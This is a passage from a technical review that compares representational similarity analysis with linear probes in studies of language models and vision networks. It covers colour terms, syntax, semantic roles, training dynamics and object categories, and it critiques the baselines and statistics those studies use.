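Here *e* is each regression's sum of squared errors. In the top recurrent layers, the representations still improved the prediction substantially, so similarity between photographs doesn't account for the whole correlation. But the control depends on the image classifier that supplied the photographs' features, and captions may share words or meanings that those features miss.

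Chrupała and colleagues conclude that researchers should always include an untrained baseline and shouldn't rely on one method. If they had used only the local probe, they would have concluded that learning barely affects how recurrent networks encode phonemes. A single untrained copy may not be enough, because its scores depend on its random weights. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with brain recordings, uses three random-weight models as a reference for its fitted linear maps and two for its geometric analyses.

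### Colour words

A probe's design can also make it succeed for reasons largely unrelated to the layer. Abdou and colleagues used both methods to compare the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA with the CIELAB colour space. They ran RSA on the 18 common colour terms and trained a linear probe to predict the CIELAB coordinates of 330 colour chips.

A chip isn't a word, so a language model has no representation of it. Abdou and colleagues therefore averaged the vectors of the terms people had used for each chip, weighting each term by how often they had used it. The probe's score, a form of selectivity, is the share of the variation in colour coordinates that the map explains on held-out chips, minus the share it explains after the coordinates are shuffled among the chips.

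The table gives the best layer's score for each model. Abdou's (2021) thesis, *Language Understanding in Humans and Artificial Neural Networks*, has the full results. In the "word alone" columns, the input was only the colour term. In the "sentences" columns, the researchers averaged the term's representation over 366 template sentences such as *the skirt is red*. FastText and the co-occurrence counts are simpler baselines that give each word a single vector.

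| Model | RSA, word alone | RSA, sentences | Probe, word alone | Probe, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| RoBERTa | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| ELECTRA | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| fastText | 0.23 | – | 0.72 | – |
| Co-occurrence within three words | 0.17 | – | 0.71 | – |

The probe scores are nearly the same for every model, while the RSA scores vary widely. The contrast is even greater when the scores are averaged over all layers. For words alone, the average RSA score is 0.01 or 0.02 in all three models, but the average probe score is between 0.64 and 0.73. Putting the words in template sentences raises the average RSA score to between 0.14 and 0.19.

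The probe's consistently high scores may come from the way the researchers represented the chips. If 70% of people call a chip *green* and 30% call it *blue*, its representation is 0.7 times the vector for *green* plus 0.3 times the vector for *blue*. If none of the 18 term vectors is a linear combination of the others, a linear map can send each term to any chosen point in colour space. A map that puts *green* and *blue* in suitable places will also put the chip between them, closer to *green*. The information about the chip's colour comes from the people who named it, and the language model only has to give each term a distinct vector. Random vectors would probably do well too, apart from the effect of the penalty on large weights.

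Shuffling the coordinates doesn't expose this problem, because it also destroys the relation between the chips' names and their colours. A baseline with random term vectors or an untrained model would have exposed it, but Abdou and colleagues used neither. A probe score of about 0.75 is therefore weak evidence that a language model encodes colour.

RSA compares the 18 terms directly, so it avoids this problem, but its evidence is modest because 18 terms make only 153 pairs and a best-layer score is the highest of many. BERT's highest RSA score, from sentences sampled from the web, was 0.26, barely above fastText's 0.23. By RSA, then, Abdou and colleagues' claim that large-scale pretraining captures the colour space "markedly better" than simple models is questionable.

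The two methods agree on some comparisons. In both, warm colours such as yellow and red match better on average than cool ones such as blue and green. The large BERT model also scores higher than a much smaller version in both, with 0.24 against 0.08 for RSA and 0.76 against 0.73 for the probe.

### The same reasoning in six formats

In *Beyond Language*, a preprint, Yuan and Su (2026) tested whether five language models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters represent a piece of reasoning in the same way when it is written in different forms, such as English and Python. They used 18 concepts, including proportional reasoning and modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q). Each concept had three examples, each written in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps, which gave 324 stimuli. They took the representation from the last token, the final word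 or piece of a word in the text.

Yuan and Su used one 0/1 hypothesis matrix for shared concepts and another for shared formats. They trained a probe to identify the concept from stimuli in one format, then tested it on another format. Chance accuracy was 5.6%.

They also tried to isolate the part of the representation that encodes the concept. They averaged each concept's representations over all formats and examples, which cancels much of the variation due to format. They then computed the ten directions in which the 18 averages differ most. The last three columns show the results when only these ten directions are kept.

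| Model | Concept RSA | Format RSA | Probe | Concept RSA, 10 directions | Format RSA, 10 directions | Probe, 10 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.100 | 0.430 | 32.7% | 0.317 | 0.118 | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.126 | 0.501 | 52.8% | 0.357 | 0.056 | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.150 | 0.485 | 59.8% | 0.367 | 0.009 | 68.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.165 | 0.525 | 53.9% | 0.368 | 0.015 | 71.9% |
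| Mistral-7B | 0.200 | 0.529 | 60.3% | 0.366 | 0.008 | 70.5% |

In the full representations, the probe identifies concepts at 6 to 11 times the chance rate, while the concept RSA scores are low. Yet the two methods rank the five models in the same order, except that Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B change places.

The concept scores are also less low than they look, because ties limit them. If a share *p* of all pairs has the value 0 and the layer's distances contain no ties, the highest possible Spearman correlation with a 0/1 matrix is

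$$\rho_{\max}=\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

About 5% of the pairs share a concept and 16% share a format, so the highest possible scores are 0.39 for concept and 0.64 for format. The concept scores reach 26–52% of their maximum and the format scores 67–82% of theirs. Format still organises the representations more than concept does, but the difference is smaller than in the raw scores.

In the ten directions, concept RSA comes close to its limit and format RSA falls almost to zero. This fits the explanation that the concept accounts for a small part of the variance and format for most of the rest. But Yuan and Su chose the directions using the concept labels, so some improvement was inevitable. They therefore also extracted directions from nine of the concepts and tested them on the other nine. In that test, Mistral-7B's concept score was 0.33, well above the 0.20 in its full representations.

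That comparison is misleading because a larger share of pairs match when there are only nine concepts, which raises the limit to 0.53. As a share of the limit, Mistral's score rose only from 52% to 62%, while GPT-2 XL's rose from 26% to 53%. The comparison for the probe has a similar problem. The probe identified Mistral's held-out concepts 36% of the time, which Yuan and Su compare with the 5.6% expected from guessing among 18 concepts. If the probe had only nine to choose from, guessing would give 11%.

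Another reason for caution about all these results is that the same three examples of each concept appear in every format. A number in an English sentence may recur in the Python version, for example, so both methods may partly detect such overlaps instead of the reasoning.

### Do the models use the shared directions?

In their first intervention, Yuan and Su replaced the last token's representation with that of the same concept in another format, and counted how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. When they put an English representation into a mathematical text, 65–73% stayed the same, compared with only 16–22% when they put it into code. A single RSA score or an average probe accuracy over all formats would not show this difference.

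In a second experiment, Yuan and Su replaced only the ten concept directions, and 90–96% of the top tokens stayed the same. Replacing the ten highest-variance directions preserved 60–74%, and replacing everything preserved 44–56%. They conclude that the ten concept directions carry information that the model can use in any format. But the top tokens would also stay the same if the model made little use of those directions. Replacing ten random directions preserved about 99% of the top tokens.

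All five estimates for the concept directions lie above their own 95% confidence intervals, so the estimates and intervals can't describe the same quantity. For GPT-2 XL, for example, the estimate is 0.904 and the interval runs from 0.82 to 0.89.

Deleting directions tests more directly whether a model needs them. Yuan and Su measured the effect with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the next-token probabilities don't change. Deleting the ten concept directions had a much smaller effect (0.05 to 0.43) than deleting five format directions (0.70 to 2.02). Yuan and Su don't report the effect of deleting ten random directions, the control that Elazar and colleagues used for BERT, so we can't tell how much of the concept directions' effect is specific to the concepts.

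A swap is more informative if it should change the model's answer in a predictable way. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told language models that the days of the week had a new order and asked which day came a certain number of steps after another. They then replaced the activations for one day with those for a different day. At the most effective layers, Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B, the two large models they studied most closely, always answered as if asked about the substituted day, using the new order. A random vector of the same length changed either model's answer in this way only 14% of the time, the rate expected by chance with seven days.

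### When the methods agree

In David and Fomin's study, RSA also agrees with other evidence. Their hypothesis matrix contained the distances between days around a circle in the new order. Gemma-31B's representations scored 0.87 with this matrix and −0.03 with a matrix for the normal order. Across eight models, the RSA score correlated at 0.93 with how cleanly the days formed a ring in a two-dimensional plot, and at 0.83 with how often the model correctly named the next day. Larger models tend to do better on all of these measures, so the correlations don't show that RSA would predict a model's accuracy independently of its size. David and Fomin compare RSA with probes only qualitatively, noting that it finds the same kind of ring that earlier researchers had found with other methods.

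Averaging probably explains much of this agreement. David and Fomin averaged each day's representation over many differently worded questions, then subtracted the mean of all the days. In another experiment, they told the models that made-up tokens formed a tree, and asked about it using 36 types of question. The question type accounted for 97% of the variation in the positions of the representations. After averaging over questions, the representations of a four-level tree in Gemma-31B still scored 0.73 against a matrix of differences in depth. Without averaging, the wording would have dominated the distances between representations, although a probe with enough training examples could still have ignored it.

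The same reasoning applies to the other studies. Averaging over an utterance reduces variation that affects only single moments of speech, and averaging a colour word over template sentences reduces the effect of any one sentence. The drawback is that the result describes an average that the network never computes for any single input.

The two methods are also likely to agree when the property is the main source of variation, because it should then be easy to find with either one. In Cacioli's study of written numbers, the hypothesis with a step at 10 scored between 0.70 and 0.96 in each model's best layer. He also trained a regularised linear probe to find the direction that separates numbers below 10 from the rest. With only 17 numbers and thousands of units, the probe's success would have been weak evidence by itself. But the direction of greatest variance, which he calculated without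 labels, had an average correlation of 0.83 with the same distinction.

Before running RSA, a researcher can check whether it is likely to agree with a probe by fitting regressions in both directions between the activations and the property being studied. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) treats the two directions as measuring different things. Predicting the property from the activations, as a probe does, measures how well the property can be recovered. Predicting the activations from the property measures how much of the layer's geometry the property accounts for. If both scores are high, RSA and the probe will probably agree.

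Another check is to remove the directions with the most variance and recompute the RSA score. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* does this to test whether a few dominant directions account for the match between a language model and a brain. With a hypothesis matrix, a higher score would suggest that the dominant directions had been masking the property, while a collapse would suggest that the match depended on them.

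The two methods can disagree even about a property that the network has to output. They agreed in the arithmetic networks trained on value and depth, which had RSA scores of 0.62 and 0.72 for their own targets. But Lampinen and colleagues' networks also had to output the hard feature, which took up only about 5% of the variance. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) gives a mathematical reason in the simple case of deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. Many different sets of weights compute the same function, and some families of these solutions let the similarities between hidden representations vary freely. RSA scores then vary unpredictably from one solution to another, although the output stays the same. RSA reliably reflects what such a network computes only if further constraints on the solution allow a single pattern of similarities.

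## What has the method shown about language models?

The most informative RSA studies of language models compare a score with the one for an untrained network, a rival hypothesis or another stage of training.

### Syntax trees in BERT

In 2019, Chrupała and Alishahi tested whether BERT's sentence representations reflect syntax. They used the tree kernel to compare annotators' syntax trees for 2,002 English sentences from blogs, newsgroups, emails, reviews and question-and-answer sites. They used the large version of BERT, which has 24 layers, and took the vector of a special token at the start of each sentence, which researchers often use to represent the whole sentence. They also tested InferSent, a recurrent network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and a bag of words, which counts how often each word occurs.

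| Sentence vectors | Strict matching (λ = 1) | Looser matching (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | −0.01 | 0.18 |
| InferSent, untrained | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| InferSent, trained | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| BERT, untrained, best layer | −0.07 | 0.14 |
| BERT, trained, best layer | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| BERT, trained, last layer | 0.03 | 0.16 |

With strict matching, only the trained networks score above zero. This is better evidence that they learned some syntax than the result with looser matching, because neither shared words nor the network's design produces a positive correlation without training. With looser matching, word counts alone score 0.18, which must come from properties that tend to accompany similar trees. For example, two sentences that use *the* often both have many noun phrases that begin with a determiner. Training raises BERT's score by 0.25 with strict matching, to 0.18, and by 0.18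 with looser matching, to 0.32.

Strict matching also has a weakness, because the correlation depends heavily on the few pairs with nearly identical trees. Many of those pairs are probably short sentences, so a layer that grouped short sentences together might score well without encoding their syntax. Chrupała and Alishahi did not score a matrix of sentence lengths, which would have tested this.

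BERT's scores peaked between layers 15 and 22, depending on λ and on whether Chrupała and Alishahi used plain RSA or a fitted version, and then declined. They conclude that the final layers are increasingly devoted to things other than syntax. Those layers may still encode syntax, though, because the scores could also decline if other features took up more of the variance.

A probe could also have compared the layers, for instance by predicting the depth of each sentence's tree, but measuring the match with whole trees would have been hard because the probe would have had to output a tree.

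### Which noun does a verb's vector reflect?

Lepori and McCoy kept the network fixed and varied the hypothesis. Their stand-in vectors joined a verb to its subject, to another noun in the sentence or to a noun that the sentence did not contain. They did the same for pronouns, where the rivals were the antecedent (the noun that the pronoun refers to) and a noun that it can't refer to. BERT's vectors gave these scores:

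| BERT's vector for | Subject or antecedent | Other noun | Absent noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb, sentence with a prepositional phrase | 0.524 | 0.478 | 0.440 |
| Verb, sentence with a relative clause | 0.667 | 0.651 | 0.600 |
| Reflexive pronoun (*himself*) | 0.717 | 0.696 | 0.663 |
| Ordinary pronoun (*him*) | 0.726 | 0.715 | 0.691 |

The last column shows why Lepori and McCoy interpret only the differences between scores. A noun that isn't in the sentence can't have affected BERT's vector, yet the hypothesis that contains it scores 0.440. That score comes from the other half of the stand-in vector, which identifies the verb as *is* or *are*, and most of the subject's 0.524 comes from there too. The subject scores only 0.084 higher than the absent noun, and the other noun scores 0.038 higher.

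The comparison between the two nouns in the sentence is the safest, because any noun could fill either position and both nouns had the same grammatical number. Lepori and McCoy don't say whether they also matched the absent noun in number. If they didn't, part of its disadvantage could come from number rather than from its absence.

They drew 100 random samples of 200 sentences, and the subject scored higher than the other noun consistently enough for a p-value below 0.001. But all the samples came from the same 1,863 sentences (1,869 for relative clauses). Drawing more samples would have lowered the p-value without adding new sentences, so the test shows only that the result is stable within this corpus.

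In *The doctors by the cars are ugly*, the noun closest to the verb is *cars*, so closeness can't explain the subject's higher score. But the subject is also the first noun in every sentence, which could explain it. The pronoun experiments control for noun order. In *The person believes that the politician loves himself*, the antecedent is the second noun, and changing *himself* to *him* makes it the first. The antecedent scores higher in both cases, although only by 0.021 and 0.011.

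A third experiment tested which word dominates BERT's vector for a whole sentence. The main verb scored highest, which matches its position as the head of the sentence in dependency grammar. For sentences like *A scary lawyer likes the red chair*, the verb scored 0.313, the object 0.132, the subject 0.094, and the two adjectives lower still. A verb that was not in the sentence scored 0.014.

This comparison is less fair than the one between nouns. The verbs, subjects and objects came from separate lists of ten words each, and the distances between the ten verbs may happen to be more alike in GloVe and BERT than the distances between the nouns are. The separate lists might also explain why the object scored higher than the subject, a result for which Lepori and McCoy have no explanation.

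### Why did their probe fail?

Lepori and McCoy also tried a linear probe, which they report in an appendix. They joined BERT's vector for the verb to the GloVe vector of another word in the sentence and trained a logistic regression to predict whether that word was the subject. In the sentences with prepositional phrases, five of the six candidate words are not the subject, so always predicting "no" is right 83% of the time. The trained probe was right 83.2% of the time and identified only 0.3% of the subjects. Their probes for relative clauses and pronouns also did no better than guessing the majority class.

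The linear probe would have failed at this task even if BERT's vector for the verb had encoded the subject perfectly, so its failure is not clear evidence in favor of RSA. The probe scores each candidate word by adding a contribution from the word to a contribution from the verb's vector. Within one sentence, the verb's contribution is the same for every candidate, so only the words determine their ranking. If the probe ranks *doctors* above *cars* in *The doctors by the cars are ugly*, it also does so in *The cars by the doctors are ugly*, and one of the two rankings must be wrong.

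A fairer probe would predict the subject noun directly from the verb's vector. Another option is a bilinear probe, which multiplies activations from the two vectors, so it can check whether they match. Such probes might well find both nouns. Lepori and McCoy cite earlier work in which probes recovered several linguistic features from every word in a sentence. They argue that ordinary probes are therefore poorly suited to showing which noun BERT encodes more strongly, but acknowledge that measuring description length could make probes suitable for questions of degree.

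### Who did what to whom?

The subject of a sentence can be the one acted on, as in *The author was saved by the lawyer*, where the lawyer does the saving. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models represent who acts and who is acted on. They studied BERT, the small version of GPT-2, and two larger models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion).

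Denning and colleagues started from 94 sentences such as *The lawyer saved the author* and made two critical variants of each. The passive, *The author was saved by the lawyer*, keeps the roles and changes the syntax, while *The author saved the lawyer* keeps the syntax and reverses the roles. The passive should be closer to the original if roles shape the representations more than syntax does, and the reversed sentence should be closer if syntax matters more. They describe this comparison of pairs as a simple form of RSA.

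The similarities between sentence representations reflected syntax but not roles, unlike people's similarity ratings, which did reflect roles. Denning and colleagues also found little evidence of role information in any subset of the hidden units. However, some attention heads, the components that control how much each word's representation draws on other words, reliably tracked roles regardless of syntax.

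Word overlap could account for some of the difference between the pairs in this example, because the reversed sentence contains exactly the same words as the original, while the passive adds *was* and *by*. A second experiment, with a wider range of constructions, is a useful check on this.

The result is compatible with Lepori and McCoy's, because a verb's vector can reflect its grammatical subject without reflecting who performed the action. It is harder to reconcile with earlier probing studies that did find role information in language models. Denning and colleagues point out that those studies often used natural text, where a model can infer the roles without analysing the syntax. In a sentence about a boy, a ball and a kick, for example, the boy is almost certainly the one kicking. A probe could therefore test whether role information is available if its sentences were equally plausible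 with the roles reversed, but it could not test whether roles affect the overall similarity of sentences as they do for people.

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) separates syntax from meaning without using hypothesis matrices. The researchers averaged the vectors of sentences with the same meaning or the same syntax to get centroids, which capture what those sentences have in common. Removing the meaning centroid's direction from a sentence's vector left its similarity to another sentence with the same syntax about the same. Syntactic similarity was high from the first layers and then stayed roughly constant, while meaning contributed most in the inner layers.

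BERT's tree scores, by contrast, peaked in the later layers. The two results need not conflict, because an RSA score for syntax also depends on how strongly a layer encodes everything else. In the 2026 study, removing the centroids also affected two probes as expected, so the probes and the geometry support the same distinction there. The researchers think their linear method probably captures only part of syntax and meaning.

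### Abstract patterns in a prompt

A hypothesis matrix can also describe a task that appears only in a model's prompt. Pinier and colleagues scored every layer of their eight models (2 to 72 billion parameters) against the matrix for abstract patterns such as ABCAABCA. In each model, the score was negligible in the early layers, peaked in the middle and declined towards the output. On average, the peak was 48% of the way through the network.

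Models that solved more of the puzzles had higher peaks, with a correlation of 0.71. With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.94. The three models with about 70 billion parameters solved 75–82% of the puzzles, and the other five solved fewer than 40%, so the correlation may reflect little more than larger models doing better on both measures.

The pattern matrix also overlaps with a simpler hypothesis based on the number of distinct words in a sequence. The eight patterns each contain between two and five distinct words, and a 0/1 matrix for whether two sequences have the same number correlates at 0.60 with the pattern matrix. A layer that encoded only this count could score that high without representing any pattern, so the count is an alternative explanation worth testing.

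A researcher could also have looked for the layers that encode the pattern by training a probe to choose among the eight patterns and testing it on new puzzles. The probe might have worked in many more layers than those around the peak, because it would need only some direction in which the patterns differ. Pinier and colleagues wanted to find the layer where the patterns form the most distinct clusters, which depends on the distances between representations.

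They then compared those layers with brain recordings from 25 people solving a visual version of the puzzles. The correlations were between 0.17 and 0.25 for activity recorded while people looked at the symbols, but none was statistically significant. For this comparison they averaged the trials into one vector per pattern, which left only 28 pairs.

### When does linguistic structure appear in training?

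Papadimitriou and Prince used snapshots to follow RSA scores over time. They studied 153 from Pythia-12B and 186 from OLMo-7B, another open model. Their stimuli were words, and the representations were vocabulary embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model looks up for its input before the first layer processes it.

They report that these embeddings correlate most strongly with linguistic structure at about 15% of training. Scores for meaning mostly levelled off. The correlation with SimLex, a set of human ratings of how similar two words are, came close to its final value within the first 10,000 of about 142,000 training steps. In Pythia, the syntax scores for parts of speech, dictionary tags and verb classes peaked early and then settled at a lower level.

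There were two exceptions. In OLMo, the score for parts of speech kept rising after an early bend in the curve. The matrix that combined parts of speech with dictionary tags had the highest score of the syntactic matrices, and its score rose more steadily and levelled off later.

Pythia's final embeddings also reflected similarity between words more than relatedness. *Car* and *truck* are similar, while *car* and *road* are related but refer to very different things. The embeddings scored 0.56 against ratings of similarity and 0.21 against ratings of relatedness. The gap was much smaller for GloVe, the older set of word vectors, which scored 0.59 and 0.50.

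The syntactic scores in Pythia may have fallen after the peak because word frequency accounted for more of the variance. The correlation with differences in frequency rank rose throughout training. Papadimitriou and Prince acknowledge that their design can't separate frequency from some of the other factors. For example, the most frequent words are often function words such as *the* and *of*.

They also found that the embeddings continued to change a great deal after the peak. The pairs of words that moved closest together were rare technical nouns and their plurals, a pattern that no matrix for parts of speech or verb classes would detect. Training also changed some words more than others. At the end, the distances among most of the less frequent words they examined still correlated with the distances among those words' random starting vectors. The correlation had disappeared only for the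 100 most frequent words.

A part-of-speech probe trained separately on each snapshot would probably improve early and stay accurate. It would show when the information appeared but miss the decline in its share of the geometry. Human similarity ratings are harder to probe for because each rating describes a pair of words. SimLex has only 999 pairs, which is little data for fitting a probe to vectors of several thousand numbers.

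### Structure that appears and then fades

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, ask how a language model can learn such structure at all. They start from *neural collapse*, a pattern researchers first observed in classifiers trained to near-zero error. In the last layer, all inputs with the same label end up with the same representation, and these representations are equally far apart. A network that recognises vehicles and animals would then place *car* as far from *truck* as from *dog*.

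Something similar should happen in language models. A long passage of text hardly ever occurs twice in the training data, so it usually appears with only one next word, which acts as its label. If shared labels don't reveal which contexts are alike, the model can't learn these similarities from the labels. Yet trained models clearly represent similarities between contexts.

Zhao and colleagues studied the question by training transformers on three toy languages. In the simplest, each input consists of an arbitrary number, a shade of colour and a kind of shape. For the input *768, dark red, small circle*, the correct output is *red circle*. Two colours and four shapes give eight labels. The network never receives the information that *red circle* has more in common with *red square* than with *blue square*.

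The study compared two hypothesis matrices, both written as similarities. The semantic matrix counts the attributes that two inputs share, so it contains 2 for two red circles, 1 for a red circle and a red square, and 0 for a red circle and a blue square. The collapse matrix contains 1 for inputs with the same label and 0 for all others. The semantic score peaked early in training, close to 1 in some networks, then fell while the collapse score kept rising. The largest networks showed both phases most clearly, so a lack of room to keep the labels apart can't explain the early structure.

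The two matrices are not independent, because both give their highest value to pairs of inputs with the same label. They correlate at 0.71 for this language, so a completely collapsed network would still have a semantic score of 0.71. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without pairs that share a label. The semantic structure was still there, which means that inputs with different labels were closer together if they shared an attribute.

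The second language has subjects, verbs and objects. The categories of the subject and verb together determine which objects can follow, and some categories are much more common than others. The third has nested phrases, and the network has to use the tree structure to find the word that determines the answer's category. In both, the semantic structure again appeared first and then weakened. In the third language it peaked later, and traces remained at the end of training, especially in the narrowest networks.

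Zhao and colleagues reproduced the sequence in a much simpler model that ignores word order and scales every representation to the same length, so the rise and fall don't require attention or many layers. Without the scaling, the simple model kept its semantic structure instead of collapsing.

These networks were trained on the same few hundred or few thousand examples up to 10,000 times. Zhao and colleagues point out that large language models are trained on most of their text about once, so they may never reach the phase in which the structure fades. The decline in Pythia's syntactic scores looks similar, but it occurs in the input vocabulary, not the last layer, and the growing influence of word frequency could explain it.

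An ordinary probe would not have detected the change. When eight labels are equally far apart, a linear probe can separate any group of them from the rest, so it would identify the colour perfectly both before and after the collapse. A better design would train the probe to tell red from blue on three of the shapes and test it on the fourth. In the semantic phase, the same direction separates the colours for every shape, so the probe would succeed. After a complete collapse, the direction it learned would not help separate the colours for the fourth shape, and its accuracy would fall to chance.

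### Matrices built from a model's own answers

In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) built their matrices from the behaviour of language models instead of a linguistic theory. They wanted to know how much of a model's internal arrangement of words an outsider could recover from its answers. They tested eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,000 common English nouns and collected more than 17.5 million responses.

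In the forced-choice task, a model saw one noun and 16 others, and picked the two most closely related to it. Each noun appeared in 313 such trials, which together covered the whole vocabulary. In the free-association task, the model named five words that came to mind, and the researchers repeated this 126 times per noun. Two nouns counted as similar if they received similar patterns of responses. The researchers correlated these similarities with the ones in each layer of the same model, and averaged the results over models, layers and ways of prompting for a representation:

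| Source of the comparison matrix | Average RSA score |
|---|---|
| Hidden layers of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| fastText word vectors | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

The gap between the two tasks shows why low scores should be interpreted cautiously. Both matrices describe how the same models relate the same words, but the free-association matrix scores less than half as high as the other. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute this to the form of the data. In free association a model can answer with any word, so two nouns rarely share many answers, and the estimate of their similarity is noisy. A researcher who had used only free association might have concluded that the models' answers have little to do with their internal geometry.

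Where the peak fell also depended on how the researchers obtained each noun's representation. The match with forced choice was best about 30% of the way through the network when they took the representation from a prompt that asked about the word, and about 72% of the way through when they averaged the word's representations over 50 ordinary sentences. Claims about which layers hold the most information of a given kind, including those about BERT's layers 15 to 22, may therefore hold only for one way of extracting the vectors.

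Most of what a model's forced-choice answers revealed was not specific to that model. Schiekiera and colleagues predicted a model's internal similarities for nouns left out of the regression fit. Word vectors, BERT and the other models together explained 56.9% of the variation on average, and adding the model's own answers raised this to 58.7%. The improvement was larger in some cases, particularly for Gemma 2 when its representations were averaged over sentences.

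It would be unsurprising if a probe could predict a model's answers from its hidden layers, since the model computes its answers from those layers. The matrix comparison instead measures how well the answers reflect the model's internal geometry. Researchers could apply the forced-choice task to commercial models whose activations they can't access, but a correlation of 0.43 in open models suggests that the result would be only a rough guide to that geometry.

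## What has it shown about vision networks and networks trained on tasks?

Images are easier to control than words, whose frequency, length and part of speech are correlated. A vision researcher can choose or draw pictures so that two properties vary independently, write a hypothesis matrix for each property, and see which matrix better matches the distances between a layer's representations of the pictures.

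### Shape or category?

Animals tend to have similar outlines, so a network that groups photographs of animals together may be grouping them by shape rather than by category. *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020) separated the two properties with two sets of greyscale images. Set A has 32 images, half of them animals. Half of the animals and half of the other objects are elongated, and the rest are compact. Set B has 54 images, one for every combination of six categories (such as animals, minerals and tools) and nine shapes. In both sets, whether two images share a shape is almost unrelated to whether they share a category.

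This balance doesn't guarantee that the hypothesis matrices are unrelated. Zeman and colleagues asked people to arrange the images by shape and by meaning, and used the resulting distances as hypotheses. The two matrices correlated at only 0.006 for Set B, but at 0.48 for Set A. With 0/1 coding, the correlation for Set A would have been −0.03. The four people who rated Set A apparently saw similarities in shape that the division into elongated and compact leaves out, or let the category influence their judgments of shape.

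For Set A, Zeman and colleagues therefore used partial correlations, which measure a layer's correlation with one matrix after removing what the other matrix explains. *Human EEG and artificial neural networks reveal disentangled representations and processing timelines* also uses partial correlations, but for natural photographs, with separate matrices for an object's real size, its size in the picture and its depth in the scene.

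Zeman and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on only a coarse description of each image's visual structure. It identified the shape of 87.5% of the images in Set A and 69% in Set B, but its accuracy on category was below chance (37.5% and 10%). A network's high category score is therefore unlikely to come from these coarse features.

They then tested every layer of four convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. All four had learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 labelled classes. In the first layer, shape scored between 0.12 and 0.24 on Set A and between 0.24 and 0.36 on Set B. Category stayed near or below the threshold for significance through most of each network and peaked in the last layer, where the Spearman correlations were:

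| Network | Set A, shape | Set A, category | Set B, shape | Set B, category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| VGG-19 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| ResNet50 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

(The paper's text puts the category scores for Set A between 0.34 and 0.42, which doesn't fit the 0.22 that its table gives for ResNet50.)

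These scores support the claim that the networks represent category separately from shape. But category does not replace shape, since on Set A shape still scores higher than category in the last layer of three of the four networks. Zeman and colleagues suggest that this is because people's judgments of shape capture abstract properties that late layers keep. The score for a matrix of simpler shape features would probably have declined more.

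The late peak for category may partly reflect training, which acts most directly on the last layer because that layer has one unit for each ImageNet class. A probe might have found category much earlier, but Zeman and colleagues didn't train probes on the layers.

### The cow-shaped mug

In an ordinary set of photographs, nearly everything that looks like an animal is an animal. *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy, Unlike Human Behavior* (Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) uses nine triads of images to separate appearance from animacy. Each triad has an animal, an ordinary object and a lookalike, such as a cow, a mug and a mug shaped like a cow. The animacy matrix groups the lookalikes with the objects, because neither is alive, while the appearance matrix groups them with the animals.

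The two matrices would be identical without the lookalikes. The full set has 27 images, which form 351 pairs. The matrices have the same value for 189 pairs, those within each of the three groups and those of an animal with an ordinary object. They differ on the other 162, which pair a lookalike with an animal or an ordinary object. The correlation between the matrices is 0.07, so a layer can't score high on one just because it matches the other.

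Bracci and colleagues compared both matrices with the last layer of two of the networks that Zeman and colleagues also used, and with people's ratings of how similar the images were:

| Source of the dissimilarities | Animacy | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.55 | −0.01 |
| People's ratings | 0.66 | 0.41 |

The networks grouped the cow mug with the mugs, even though they were never trained to distinguish animate from inanimate objects. In brain scans, by contrast, activity in the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, a high-level visual area, matched the appearance matrix better, even while people were judging whether each image showed a living animal.

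The network that scored −0.04 may still have retained some information about what the lookalikes resemble. Bracci and colleagues found that, in both networks, each lookalike was on average closer to its own animal than to the other eight. This may only reflect details that a particular pair shares, such as the outline of a butterfly, so it isn't evidence of a general feature for looking like an animal. But a probe might be able to use such details. The appearance score also rose to about 0.2 in both networks shortly before the end, then fell back.

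The study also used linear classifiers, but only on the brain scans. In the high-level visual area, they identified animals, objects and lookalikes with above-chance accuracy. This accuracy alone reveals little about how the brain groups the lookalikes, because a classifier that recognised objects but guessed between animals and lookalikes would still be right about half the time on those two groups, above the chance rate of a third. The errors were more informative. In the front part of the area, the classifier confused lookalikes with animals more often than with objects, which agrees with the RSA result.

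### Can training change which matrix fits?

In *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024) asked what would make a network group lookalikes with animals, as the brain does. They took AlexNet, another convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and retrained its last two layers on different classification tasks. They scored the last layer on 99 test images, 33 from each group.

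| Training | Appearance | Animacy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Lookalikes classed with animals | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Lookalikes classed with objects | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Animals against objects, no lookalikes | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Faces, bodies and objects | 0.01 | 0.48 |

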